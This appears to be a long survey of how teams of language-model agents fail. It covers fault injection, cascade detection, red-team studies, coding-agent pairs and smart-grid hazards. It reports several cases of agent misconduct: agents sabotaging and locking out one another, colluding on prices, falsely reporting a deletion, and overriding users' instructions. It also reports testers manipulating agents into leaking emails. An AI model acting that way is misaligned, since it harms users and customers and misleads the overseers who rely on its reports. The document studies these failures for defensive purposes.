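The averages combine very different results from different frameworks. MetaGPT and AutoGen did well in nearly every test. In LangGraph, with general-knowledge questions and one kind of persuasive claim, the strict mode protected only 45% of runs, while the fast mode protected 82.5%. More checking made the result worse in this case. The paper offers only the general explanation that frameworks coordinate and route messages differently.

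The layer depends on its record of confirmed claims and on a knowledge base that the researchers built for these tasks. An operator would have to keep both up to date. If the record listed 40 rooms for a hotel and the hotel then closed ten for repairs, the layer would block the inventory agent's correct report and keep the outdated figure. Every agent would then receive the same error from a source they all trust, much as in the original experiment.

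### Detecting a spreading error during a run

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) tracks how influence spreads between agents, without judging whether any particular statement is true. After each turn, it estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict another's behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It does this for messages, shared memory, tool outputs and the way agents carry out their tasks, then combines the results in a matrix.

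The program tracks the matrix's two largest singular values. The largest is the greatest factor by which the matrix can enlarge a disturbance in a single step. The program issues a warning only when the sum of the two values grows, the largest rises and the second catches up with it. Venkatesh and colleagues interpret this pattern as influence that is growing and spreading by several routes at once. The program also checks for a path of strong links through the team before it declares a cascade. It then identifies the agent where the influence began and those that amplified it or carried it to other parts of the team.

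Singular values capture spread along one-way chains, which the spectral-radius threshold misses. In a one-way chain with links of strength 1, the spectral radius is 0 because nothing returns to an earlier agent, but the largest singular value is 1 because the first agent can still affect the second. For a short job, this one-step measure may be more useful than a long-run forecast.

Venkatesh and colleagues report that their program detected planted cascades earlier and more accurately than text filters, language-model judges and other network-based detectors, while adding less than 1% to the running time. However, true news can spread the same way as a false claim. If the payment agent announces that its provider is offline, every other agent should quickly change its plans. Venkatesh and colleagues expect ordinary collaboration to cause only brief bursts of activity, but a real emergency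 could cause a lasting change. An operator could run the detector all the time and turn on strict claim checking only after a warning, although by then the claim might have reached several agents.

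## Injecting faults into teams of agents

Xie and colleagues injected one kind of fault when they planted a false statement in a team of agents. Researchers have since injected many others into teams of language-model agents, including lost messages and contradictory instructions. Some results suggest that extra links between agents protect a team and others suggest that they spread errors, though the type of fault explains much of the conflict.

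### From Chaos Monkey to language models

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Messages Go Wrong* that many faults are too rare, too dangerous or too dependent on timing for engineers to wait for them. Engineers first imitated faults in processors and memory, and later in networks and software. The best-known tool is Chaos Monkey, which Netflix built for its servers in Amazon's cloud and released to the public in 2012. It shuts down randomly chosen servers in the live service during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. This gives developers a strong reason to build services that survive the loss of any server.

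Netflix engineers described the wider practice in *Chaos Engineering* (2016). They choose a measure of normal service, cause a realistic failure and check whether the measure holds steady. One of the engineers, Lorin Hochstein, now warns about AI agents that handle outages.

Chaos Monkey shuts down servers, a fault that is easy to define because a server either runs or does not. An agent can also keep running and send a fluent message that is wrong. To inject message faults, a tester places a program between two agents to drop, delay or rewrite what one sends to the other. The tester then runs the same task several times with the fault and several times without it.

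### Fifteen faults in three teams

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, listed 15 faults drawn from earlier studies. Some arise inside one agent, such as a forgotten message, an invented fact or a badly chosen tool, and others between agents, such as overlapping roles or a flood of duplicate messages. The researchers injected these faults by editing the agents' instructions, having GPT-5-mini rewrite agents' outputs, and copying or misdirecting messages.

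The experiments covered three teams, each run on GPT-5 and on the weaker DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that sends poor answers back for revision. Camel pairs an agent that gives instructions with one that carries them out, here on a simulated shopping site. The robustness score is the share of tasks a team still completes with the fault, out of those it completed without it.

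| Fault | Team | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan that cannot be carried out | MetaGPT | 44% | 56% |
| An invented fact | MetaGPT | 23% | 45% |
| Overlapping roles | MetaGPT | 24% | 32% |
| Overlapping roles | Table-Critic | 91% | 79% |
| An order to trust a colleague whose work contains errors | MetaGPT | 0% | 0% |
| An order to trust a colleague whose work contains errors | Table-Critic | 71% | 6% |

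The stronger model usually does better, but in the last row it does worse. The researchers told Table-Critic's judge to accept the other agent's work without checking it, then put errors into that work. GPT-5 usually obeyed, but DeepSeek-V3 often challenged the work anyway, which kept the task from failing. So a better agent doesn't always make a better team, at least if "better" includes following instructions more strictly. An operator could avoid depending on disobedience by adding a check that no instruction can switch off, such as a program that compares each answer with the source table.

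MetaGPT kept more than 93% of its successes when the researchers duplicated, looped or misdirected its messages, because its software filters out such messages before an agent reads them. This is evidence that the filters work, but it does not show that these faults are harmless in teams without them. The other two teams have no comparable message system, so the researchers could not inject these faults into them.

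Jia and colleagues conclude that a loop of criticism and revision neutralises over 40% of the faults that ruin a linear workflow. But the linear system, MetaGPT, wrote code, while the looped system, Table-Critic, answered questions about tables, so either the structure or the task could explain the difference. A fair test would give both structures the same tasks.

Chance is another problem, because the researchers ran each task once and Camel completed only 33% to 38% of its tasks even without a fault. Some of those successes were probably luck and would not have recurred in a second clean run. Camel's robustness score counts their loss as damage from the fault, and only repeating the clean run would show how many there were.

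When a fault makes an instruction vague, a low score partly measures lost information, because an agent that cannot ask the user has no way to recover the missing requirement. In one example, the injector replaces "Sort by revenue descending" with "Organize the data appropriately". Contradictory instructions cause a similar problem. In Camel with GPT-5, the researchers counted the agents as having dealt with the contradiction in 92% of cases, but the agents completed only 13% of the tasks.

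### Stopped agents, garbled messages and plausible errors

In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) followed Netflix more closely by terminating agents at random. In other tests, they replaced, deleted or shuffled words in the agents' instructions or outputs. The teams built desktop programs and websites, used tools to answer research questions, and answered difficult science questions. In the main tests, every agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025.

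Their own system gives each agent a proxy, a program through which all its messages pass. The proxy works as follows:

1. It sets a time limit for the agent's answer, and calls for a replacement if the limit passes.
2. It checks each answer against what the agent's colleagues need from that role.
3. It returns a poor answer to the agent with comments.
4. After several failed attempts, it calls for a replacement.

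A separate agent, which takes no part in the task, creates the replacement and gives it a refined description of the role.

The researchers compared this system with several alternatives, including the reviewer roles from *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. In that earlier work, agents could challenge one another's outputs, and an additional inspector corrected messages. Together, these recovered up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors. The table shows the share of desktop-program tasks that each team completed.

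| Team | No fault | Agents terminated | Outputs garbled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 71% | 7% | 23% |
| Team with reviewer roles | 68% | 4% | 47% |
| EvoMAC, a team that revises its own workflow | 73% | 48% | 64% |
| MA-Mesh | 75% | 71% | 68% |

Reviewers helped much more against garbled outputs than against terminated agents, because a reviewer has nothing to correct when no message arrives. With a simple time limit, MA-Mesh detected every terminated agent on all four sets of tasks.

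The main result somewhat overstates MA-Mesh's advantage. Lee and colleagues report an average gain of 32.5 percentage points over the team with reviewer roles, which they call the strongest competitor. But on desktop programs, EvoMAC did much better than that team under every kind of fault, and it came within 4 points of MA-Mesh when outputs were garbled.

The researchers also ran tests in which an attacker replaced an agent's output with misleading content. In these tests, MA-Mesh found far fewer of the affected agents.

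| What happens to the agent | Affected agents found, desktop programs | Affected agents found, websites |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | 100% | 100% |
| Its output arrives garbled | 82% | 75% |
| Its output becomes misleading | 56% | 60% |

Faults are harder to find when the output looks more like normal work. This does not hold for every attack, since the system found over 90% of agents whose role descriptions an attacker had changed. The measure does not count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every agent would score 100%. Lee and colleagues suspect that reviewer roles sometimes scored well for this reason.

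A much larger experiment supports the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues ran small teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, including web tasks, software repairs and office work, with three different models. They measured the share of failed runs that had continued after the fault without any immediate warning. This share was zero when the fault removed the final handover of evidence, 26% when it altered the handover's meaning, and 76% when it removed part of the handover's content but left it readable.

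Their definition of failure is strict. For some tasks, a team had to give the right answer and support it with the expected evidence. In one example, a run with a correct answer counted as a failure because three required pieces of evidence were missing. The 76% therefore includes some correct answers that nobody could verify, which an operator might regard as less serious than wrong ones.

Replacing a faulty agent helps if the fault lies in that agent's process or its particular conversation. If the fault lies in a model or database that the replacement also uses, the replacement will repeat it. MA-Mesh also assumes that its proxies and the agent that creates replacements never fail, although a fault in a shared cloud platform could stop them along with everything else running on it.

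### When extra links help

*ResMAS* found that extra agents and links make a team more resilient. It tested teams that discussed a question for three rounds and then voted. In each round, every agent had some probability of giving a random answer. The researchers raised this probability from 0 to 100% and divided the average accuracy over that range by the accuracy without faults. A lone agent whose random answers were always wrong would score 0.5. The researchers' optimised teams, with 10 to 20 agents, scored between about 0.77 and 0.86.

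In Chaos Monkey and MA-Mesh, the terminated agents fell silent and other agents took over their work. This could explain why the results conflict with those of the seeded-error experiments, in which the faulty agents kept sending messages that other agents accepted. The failed agents in *ResMAS* also kept sending messages, but their errors were harmless because they were scattered and brief. Two agents that answer at random rarely choose the same wrong answer, and an agent that failed in one round could recover in the next.

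An invented example shows how much this matters. Each agent is wrong 40% of the time, the agents don't talk to one another, and the most common answer wins the vote. The table gives the probability that the team is right.

| Number of agents | Every wrong answer is different | All wrong answers agree | One bad source misleads all agents together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 91% | 68% | 60% |
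| 15 | over 99.9% | 79% | 60% |

Two correct agents are enough to win if the wrong answers are scattered, but the correct agents need a majority if the wrong answers agree. As with the invoice checkers, adding agents doesn't help when they share a bad source. Links between the agents can make this worse, because an agent that sees four others give the same wrong answer has good reason to change its own. This moves the team from the second column of probabilities towards the third.

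The outdated notice in the seeded-error experiments was consistent, plausible and permanent, so each link between agents was another chance for it to spread. Random answers give other agents little to copy. A component with a "Byzantine fault" may send arbitrary messages, including different ones to different partners. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language-model agents withstood such faults better than traditional agents did, and proposes giving more weight to agents with higher confidence. That could help against random answers, but it would increase the influence of an agent that is confidently wrong.

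*ResMAS* also provides weaker evidence for adding links than for adding agents. Among the optimised teams, tripling the permitted number of links changed the score by between −0.023 and +0.033, averaging less than +0.01. Doubling the team from 10 to 20 agents, with the same number of links per agent, added 0.04 to 0.06 on mathematics and general knowledge but almost nothing on chess.

Zhou and colleagues found a much larger benefit from one well-placed link. In their basic team, a worker passed evidence to a verifier, which passed it to a final decision-maker. A second version added a direct link from the worker to the decision-maker. Across all faults, the second version completed 53% of its tasks, compared with about 3% for the basic team. However, the extra link always carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault, so the backup was guaranteed to be intact. When the same fault reached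 every route, the team could not recover the evidence.

Even a sound backup helped less against a wrong message than against a missing one. The link raised success by about 67 percentage points when the original evidence never arrived, and by about 42 points when it arrived altered. When the evidence was altered, the decision-maker had two conflicting versions and sometimes accepted the wrong one.

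The name of a topology is a poor guide to how well a team withstands faults. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* found "hierarchical" teams, in which two subordinates also talked to each other, the most resilient. Their performance dropped by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the hierarchical team had a supervisor that depended on a single worker, and it completed only 3% of its tasks under faults. To judge whether a team can survive a fault, an operator should therefore check where else the same information is available and whether the fault could reach that place too.

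### Scoring recovery

Most of these scores count completed tasks, so they give little information about how a service behaves during a disturbance. Engineers can describe a disturbance by how far performance drops, how long it takes to recover, and the area between normal and actual performance on a graph over time, which combines depth and duration.

Suppose system A falls from 100% of its normal performance to 60% and recovers steadily over 20 minutes. It loses ½ × 40 × 20 = 400 percentage-point minutes, equivalent to four minutes of total outage. System B falls only to 80% but stays there for an hour before returning to normal. It loses 20 × 60 = 1,200 percentage-point minutes, equivalent to twelve minutes of total outage. If each system normally completes ten bookings a minute, A loses 40 bookings and B loses 120. A test that records only the lowest point would make B look more resilient.

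The length of the test matters as well:

| Test ends after | Loss in A | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 300 | 200 |
| 20 minutes | 400 | 400 |
| 60 minutes | 400 | 1,200 |

B looks better in a ten-minute test, the two look equal in a twenty-minute test, and only a longer test shows that A loses far less. The area is not always the right measure either. If a hospital's booking system becomes dangerous below 70%, A spends five minutes below that level and B never drops below it. Before running the test, the operator has to decide which kind of loss matters.

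The score in *ResMAS* is also an area under a curve, but its horizontal axis is the probability of failure rather than time, so it doesn't measure how quickly a team recovers. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) comes closer. It reports on ten methods for controlling simulated household robots in 400 tasks, and its recovery cost adds up the extra planning, movement and risk between a disturbance and the return to acceptable work. Two of the methods, Reflexion and CoPAL, completed nearly the same share of their tasks (56.3% and 55.8%), but their recovery costs differed by a factor of 4.8.

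The same paper adapts Woods's idea of graceful extensibility. The testers increase the stress step by step, as in the drill proposed earlier for remote robotaxi staff, and record the highest level at which performance is still acceptable. The result therefore depends on which stresses they choose and what they count as acceptable.

### What fault injection misses

A tester can only inject a fault that someone has thought of. Shutting down one of the AWS Enactors would probably not have revealed the defect behind the October 2025 outage, because the other two would have kept working. To reveal it, a tester would have had to delay one Enactor until another had begun its clean-up. Random delays might eventually have produced this timing, but only if the tester had thought to inject delays as well as shutdowns.

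Records of real failures help testers choose which faults to inject. MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues (2025), divides the failures of agent teams into flaws in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) explains how the taxonomy helps distinguish failures that look alike. An agent that seems stuck in a loop may be repeating a step, or the conversation may have restarted from the beginning, and the two problems need different repairs. Meiklejohn considers misalignment the hardest category to fix, because agents misjudge what other agents need to know and better-worded instructions don't help.

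Misalignment is also hard to inject. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes it as a breakdown in the flow of critical information between agents, which need not involve a false message. In the booking network, the inventory agent might never mention its one-minute limit because no other agent asked. A tester has no faulty part to imitate, and can only run the agents together under varied conditions and watch for problems. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) injects faults into messages, model calls and tool calls, but does not yet cover workflow, memory or coordination faults.

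Some failures result from load rather than a fault. *The Evaluation Substrate Matters* (2026) presents a benchmark that varies the number of requests, the queues and the retry rules along with the agents. Without such variation, a team could pass every test under light load and still fail under heavy load because its own retries overload it.

Most test teams are also small. The main experiment by Zhou and colleagues used at most four agents, and *ResMAS* used at most 20. In the earlier calculation, adding a fourth identical agent made the group unstable, so a good result for a small team does not guarantee one for a larger team.

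Runs are also short. MA-Mesh took about four and a half minutes per task on average, whereas some of the worst effects of the AWS outage began hours after the first failure. A test that ends when the agents deliver an answer cannot detect a backlog that builds over a morning, or an error that enters a shared database and misleads another team the following week.

Company boundaries are the hardest limit to remove. Netflix could shut down its own servers, but a hotel company cannot shut down a bank's payment agent to see how its own booking agent responds. It can build a simulated bank, but the simulation will fail only in the ways the company expects. Testing with the real partner requires permission, a way to reverse any charges and an agreement about who pays for damage. San Francisco's transport agency asked for joint exercises with robotaxi companies after the blackout, and operators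 of interdependent agents could write similar exercises into their contracts. These exercises would include only the companies that had signed, and the agents might also depend on a shared supplier that had not.

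## Experiments with agents that share machines and message channels

Some researchers let agents interact in a realistic environment for hours or weeks and record what goes wrong, rather than injecting chosen faults. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks while twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail.

### Six agents and twenty testers

Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two (Doug and Mira) ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a chat server it shared with people and other agents. The agents could run commands freely and rewrite their own instructions. Each had an owner, but other people could also send it requests.

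The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents withstood the testers. Many of the eleven are security failures of a single agent, such as giving a stranger a list of 124 emails. Others affected the wider system. When a tester asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret, Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered to erase its whole mail setup and did so once the tester agreed. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the mail software. Shapira and colleagues point out that such a report leaves a false record, which people and other agents may rely on.

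The agents passed each other both useful knowledge and bad instructions. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two worked out together why Doug's method failed on Mira's machine. After a tester persuaded Ash to follow an outside document that the tester could edit, Ash sent the document's link to another agent without being asked.

Doug and Mira both rejected a message claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, and each took the other's agreement as confirmation. They were right to reject it, but their agreement added little because both had relied on the same chat account that the message described as stolen, much as the invoice checkers had shared a price list.

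Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they occur. The testers were looking for failures and did not document every unsuccessful attempt to cause them. People also started most of the agents' actions. The results can't be used to compare Kimi with Claude, because the testers gave the two models different tests. Even two agents on the same model could respond differently to the same request. When a tester asked both Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira about the request, and Mira became more cautious.

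### A conversation that lasted nine days

The longest failure grew out of a false alarm. An owner saw two agents answering each other without end and shut one down, then learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The testers decided to try to cause a real loop, and made four attempts:

1. A tester asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing changed. Ash stopped after about three minutes.
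2. A tester asked Ash to monitor a file that each check would alter. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
3. A tester asked Ash and Flux to compare notes. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began to post its source code, but sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.
4. A tester told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

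During the last exchange the two agents designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a task to check for new messages indefinitely.

The agents used few tokens. Sixty thousand over nine days is about 6,700 a day, and the strictest claim-checking layer tested by Xie and colleagues used nearly as many on a single task. The agents were also following their instructions, which had no end point. Larger groups following the same rule would use far more tokens. If every agent answers every message from every other agent separately, each message leads to one reply in a group of two, two in a group of three and three in a group of four.

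| Round | New messages, two agents | New messages, three agents | New messages, four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 32 | 243 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 59,049 |

Ash and Flux had a growth factor of exactly 1, so their exchange neither grew nor died out. A third agent would have doubled the traffic in every round. If an operator tried to stop such loops by limiting each chain to ten replies, two agents would send 11 messages in total, but three would send 2,047. A limit on the total number of messages is safer because it caps traffic regardless of the group's size.

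### Coding agents in pairs

Testers provoked most of those failures, but agents can also interfere with each other when everyone involved wants them to succeed. In *CooperBench*, a study from Stanford University and the software company SAP, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The agents worked on separate copies and could not see each other's, but they could exchange messages at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. The features were compatible, but adding them often meant changing the same code.

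Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features alone. (The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 30%. The five models include two weaker ones that did badly even alone and so had less to lose.)

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits in most models but did not significantly increase task completion. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still disagree on what the code should do. In one case, they divided the lines but never discussed the values their features would use. The researchers read 50 failed runs and found that the most common cause, in 42% of them, was an agent that carried on as if its partner's announced work did not exist. The Stanford HAI article *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes one agent's warning that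 its partner's planned edit would clash with its own, but the partner made the edit anyway.

In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell as the researchers added agents. Some decline would occur even if the agents never interfered with one another, because more features have to work at once. Two simple models, both starting from the observed result for two agents, help to judge the rest of the decline. The first assumes that each agent's feature works or fails independently. The second assumes that success depends only on whether each pair of agents is compatible, and a team of four has six pairs.

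| Agents | Observed success | Features fail independently | Every pair must be compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 46.5% | 57% | 32% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 47% | 10% |

The observed figures fall between the two models' predictions. Extra features alone probably don't explain the decline, although 46 tasks from three sets are too few to be sure. The 25% figure also comes from AI models released in 2025 and from agents that could not read each other's code. Agents with access to a shared copy of the code might notice a conflict sooner.

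### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies risks from the company's models, tested newer models in August 2026. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one of the team's experiments, in which three instances of the same model each had to rewrite the same backend (the part of a service that runs on the server) in a different programming language. Each instance had its own machine, and the backend ran on a fourth. The instances started with no information about one another. The team watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

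Every model soon treated the other agents as saboteurs and retaliated. Agents stopped one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own software as something harmless. Each was still trying to finish the job its user had assigned.

Each run ended when one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all of them agreed on a truce, or time ran out with the conflict still going. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models tested, ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

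Even when the agents call a truce, at least two of the three users do not get what they asked for, because the backend can end up in only one language. Better models are therefore further from solving this problem than they appear. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest and the losers gave up their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but favoured Rust. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the experiments, objects that the agents made a decision that belonged to the users. In other runs the agents cleaned up, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene, which left the decision with people.

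The 98% also includes runs in which one agent first locked the others out and later restored their access. The figure is not an estimate for deployed systems. The commentary notes that the researchers created the conflict, gave the agents administrator rights, tested only Claude models, and published no formal paper or code. Anthropic says that behaviour in real deployments inspired the experiment but gives no details.

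### Agents with a forum

In one Anthropic experiment, 45 agents cooperated through a shared forum, searching 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewing one another's findings. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so its first 6.5 million tokens would have produced about 64. But about half of the group's findings were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so running both methods is better than choosing one. With Opus 4.8, the group found 41 flaws.

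This task suits a group because the agents barely depend on one another, so one that misses a flaw does not spoil the others' work. Anthropic also tried a task in which agents depend more on one another. It asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, and all the games were bad. The agents in each group shared a forum and a code repository, where they proposed changes and merged them into the common version. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged or closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most changes while its agents also worked on shared files, though they shared a lot only by comparison with the other models.

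Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. In another test, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the programs sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

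Two experiments tested whether agents reach correct conclusions when information is unreliable or scattered. In one, an agent chose between options such as travel routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As that rate rose across runs, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In the other, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, and the decisive facts were scattered among individual members. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of runs. Groups on the other models did so in 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected by chance.

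### Would stronger models remove these failures?

| Test | Weakest results | Strongest results |
|---|---|---|
| Merging changes to a shared game | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left most changes unmerged | Sonnet 5 merged most changes and worked on shared files |
| Conflicting tasks on one backend | Most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or never settled | 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce |
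| Spotting a lying scout | Sonnet models fell to 62% accuracy | Mythos 5 stayed near 85% |
| Combining scattered facts | 17% to 36% for every model except Mythos 5 | About 85% for Mythos 5 |

Newer models did better on most of the measures that Anthropic reports by model, which is evidence that better agents make better networks. Anthropic concludes that coordination does not arise naturally from greater intelligence or from well-behaved individuals. That seems too strong for the tasks in the last two rows, where the agents were working toward the right answer but lacked the skill to find it together. Failures of this kind, including Flux's confusion about its own messages, may well become less common as models improve.

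The experiment with scattered facts also shows the limits of testing agents individually. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, whichever model it used. An operator who ran only that test would have seen no difference between Mythos 5 and models that usually chose wrongly in groups.

Skill helps less when the agents' goals conflict. The three migration tasks were incompatible from the start, so a stronger agent can only change how the conflict ends. It may end the conflict sooner and with less damage, or it may use its skill to win. Anthropic notes that Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. It also writes that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user's goals, and that the model's internal workings indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive, so better knowledge of right and wrong would not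 be enough to prevent them.

A lack of rules for shared resources is a separate problem, because each agent can make it worse by acting sensibly. Suppose ten agents compete for places on a server that picks requests at random. If each asks once a minute, each gets a tenth of the places. If one agent starts asking 1,800 times a minute, it gets 1,800 of every 1,809 places. The others then have good reason to copy it. Once they all do, each gets a tenth again, but the server has to handle 18,000 requests a minute instead of ten. A more capable agent would probably discover this strategy sooner. If the server handled agents in turn, asking more often would gain them nothing.

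Capable agents might instead write the missing rules themselves, as Ash and Flux did with their protocol and the Mythos 5 agents did with their contest. But rules that suit the agents may not suit anyone else. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight selling agents with identical costs each had to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and used a public list to match prices to the penny when they didn't. In both cases they coordinated at their customers' expense. Anthropic doesn't report the pricing or job-queue results by model, so these experiments cannot show whether newer models behave differently.

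Shapira and colleagues similarly distinguish failures that better engineering could fix from those that come from the design of language models. A model receives its owner's orders and a stranger's text in the same stream of words, and cannot reliably tell which has authority. They warn that greater capability could widen the gap between what agents can do and what they can do safely.

### Ownership, locks, budgets and escalation

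The researchers and the commentary propose several remedies, but few of them have any experimental support.

| Remedy | Evidence in these studies |
|---|---|
| A channel for messages | Khatua and colleagues tested it: fewer conflicting edits, no significant gain in completed tasks |
| Assigned roles, or one agent as chief executive | Anthropic tested both through instructions, with little effect |
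| Ownership, where one agent is responsible for each file | No study imposed it, but pairs that planned in their first message had fewer conflicting edits (29% of runs instead of 52%) |
| Locks, which let one agent at a time change something | No test |
| Budgets for requests, tokens or running time | No test |
| Escalation to a person under a fixed rule | No test, though some agents asked for help unprompted |

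The chief executive's failure is weak evidence against central control because, according to the commentary, that agent had the title but no power to cancel work or set budgets. A coordinator that controlled access to the repository might do better.

Ownership has somewhat more support. The benefit of early planning appeared at seven of eight difficulty levels, so it was not just a sign of easy tasks. Ownership prevents clashes over who edits what, but the Stanford pairs often failed because their features did not fit together. Khatua and colleagues therefore also suggest commitments that a partner can check, such as an exact description of how two pieces of code will connect. Stanford HAI adds regular checks of the combined code during the work. Both also recommend training models to coordinate, since rewording the agents' instructions brought only marginal gains.

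A lock on the backend would have kept the three agents from overwriting one another if they lacked the administrator rights to remove it, but it would not have settled which language to use. The first agent to take the lock would have finished its migration, and the other two users would have found out afterwards.

Budgets suit the queue and the endless conversation because the harm in both comes from volume. The commentary recommends that the system enforce budgets, permissions and stopping rules so that agents cannot negotiate them away. It also recommends that someone other than the agents decide whether a task is complete.

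Escalation is the only one of these remedies that addresses conflicting goals directly, because people can change the goals. An operator could require agents to stop and ask a person whenever another agent has undone their work twice. But if each agent asks only its own user, all three users may tell their agents to continue. The request has to reach someone with authority over the shared backend, and nobody in the experiment had that authority.

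## A power grid run by agents: finding hazards before deployment

The agents in Anthropic's backend experiment fought over a test machine, so nobody lost a real service. A power company cannot study its agents this way, because a failed experiment could black out a city. It has to look for hazards on paper and in simulations first. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes a hypothetical grid run by AI agents and how it might fail. The same grid can serve as a test case for two established methods of hazard analysis.

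### The imagined grid

A smart grid uses digital communication to match the supply of electricity with demand. In the scenario, agents work at four levels.

| Level | Agents | Their work |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Agents for heating, appliances, solar panels and the battery, under one energy manager | Keep the home comfortable at the lowest cost |
| Virtual power plant | An aggregator | Pools many homes and sells their combined supply and flexibility |
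| National grid | Agents for forecasts, congestion and reserves | Help human operators keep the grid stable |
| International links | Agents for trading and frequency | Balance flows between countries |

Prices, weather forecasts, grid measurements and requests to change demand pass between these levels. Neighbouring homes may have contracts with different companies, but their power flows through the same wires.

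Darius and colleagues describe four ways the grid could go wrong. The simplest is herding. An optimistic forecast leads several trading agents to buy electricity, which raises the price. Other agents buy because the price is rising, and reports of the rise in the trade news attract more buyers until the price collapses. Pricing agents might also learn to raise prices together without exchanging messages, as each finds that its rivals match its increases. A mixture of agents that follow trends, bet against them or manipulate them could make prices swing unpredictably. Finally, agents might develop signals that people cannot read. In one study they cite, agents that sent messages only when necessary communicated 30–40% less while keeping the voltage at least as stable. But operators who cannot read such messages would struggle to notice a fault or an attack.

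The study doesn't simulate this grid or give any probabilities. Its evidence for herding comes from participants in energy markets during oil-price swings and economic crises, not from AI agents. Its evidence for collusion is closer to the scenario, because Paudel and Das simulated competing car-charging companies with learning agents and measured moderate collusion. Italy's 2003 blackout is a real precedent for failures that cross between networks, since the power failure disrupted communications, which made the blackout worse.

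In a second scenario, on social welfare, agents for government offices deal with agents for citizens. One office's agent rates an applicant as high-risk because of details such as a postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity. Other offices' agents receive the rating without the data behind it and treat it as fact. They also seem to confirm it, because they use similar data. The applicant then faces more checks, which find more irregularities and appear to justify the rating. Some people stop applying, and the offices mistake the drop in applications for a drop in need. Darius and colleagues know of no such network in use. They extrapolate from conventional systems such as SyRI, a Dutch program for detecting welfare fraud that the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods.

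### Classifying and drawing emergence

Behaviour is emergent if it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and nobody could deduce it from the parts alone. Darius and colleagues classify emergent behaviour using Fromm's 2005 taxonomy.

| Type | Defining feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The whole does not feed back on its parts | A mechanical clock |
| IIa | Feedback from the whole leads to a stable balance | People correct false web content before AI models train on it |
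| IIb | Feedback from the whole leads to instability | Herding and collusion on the grid |
| III | Many feedback loops, some reinforcing and some restraining | A market with trend-followers, their opponents and manipulators |
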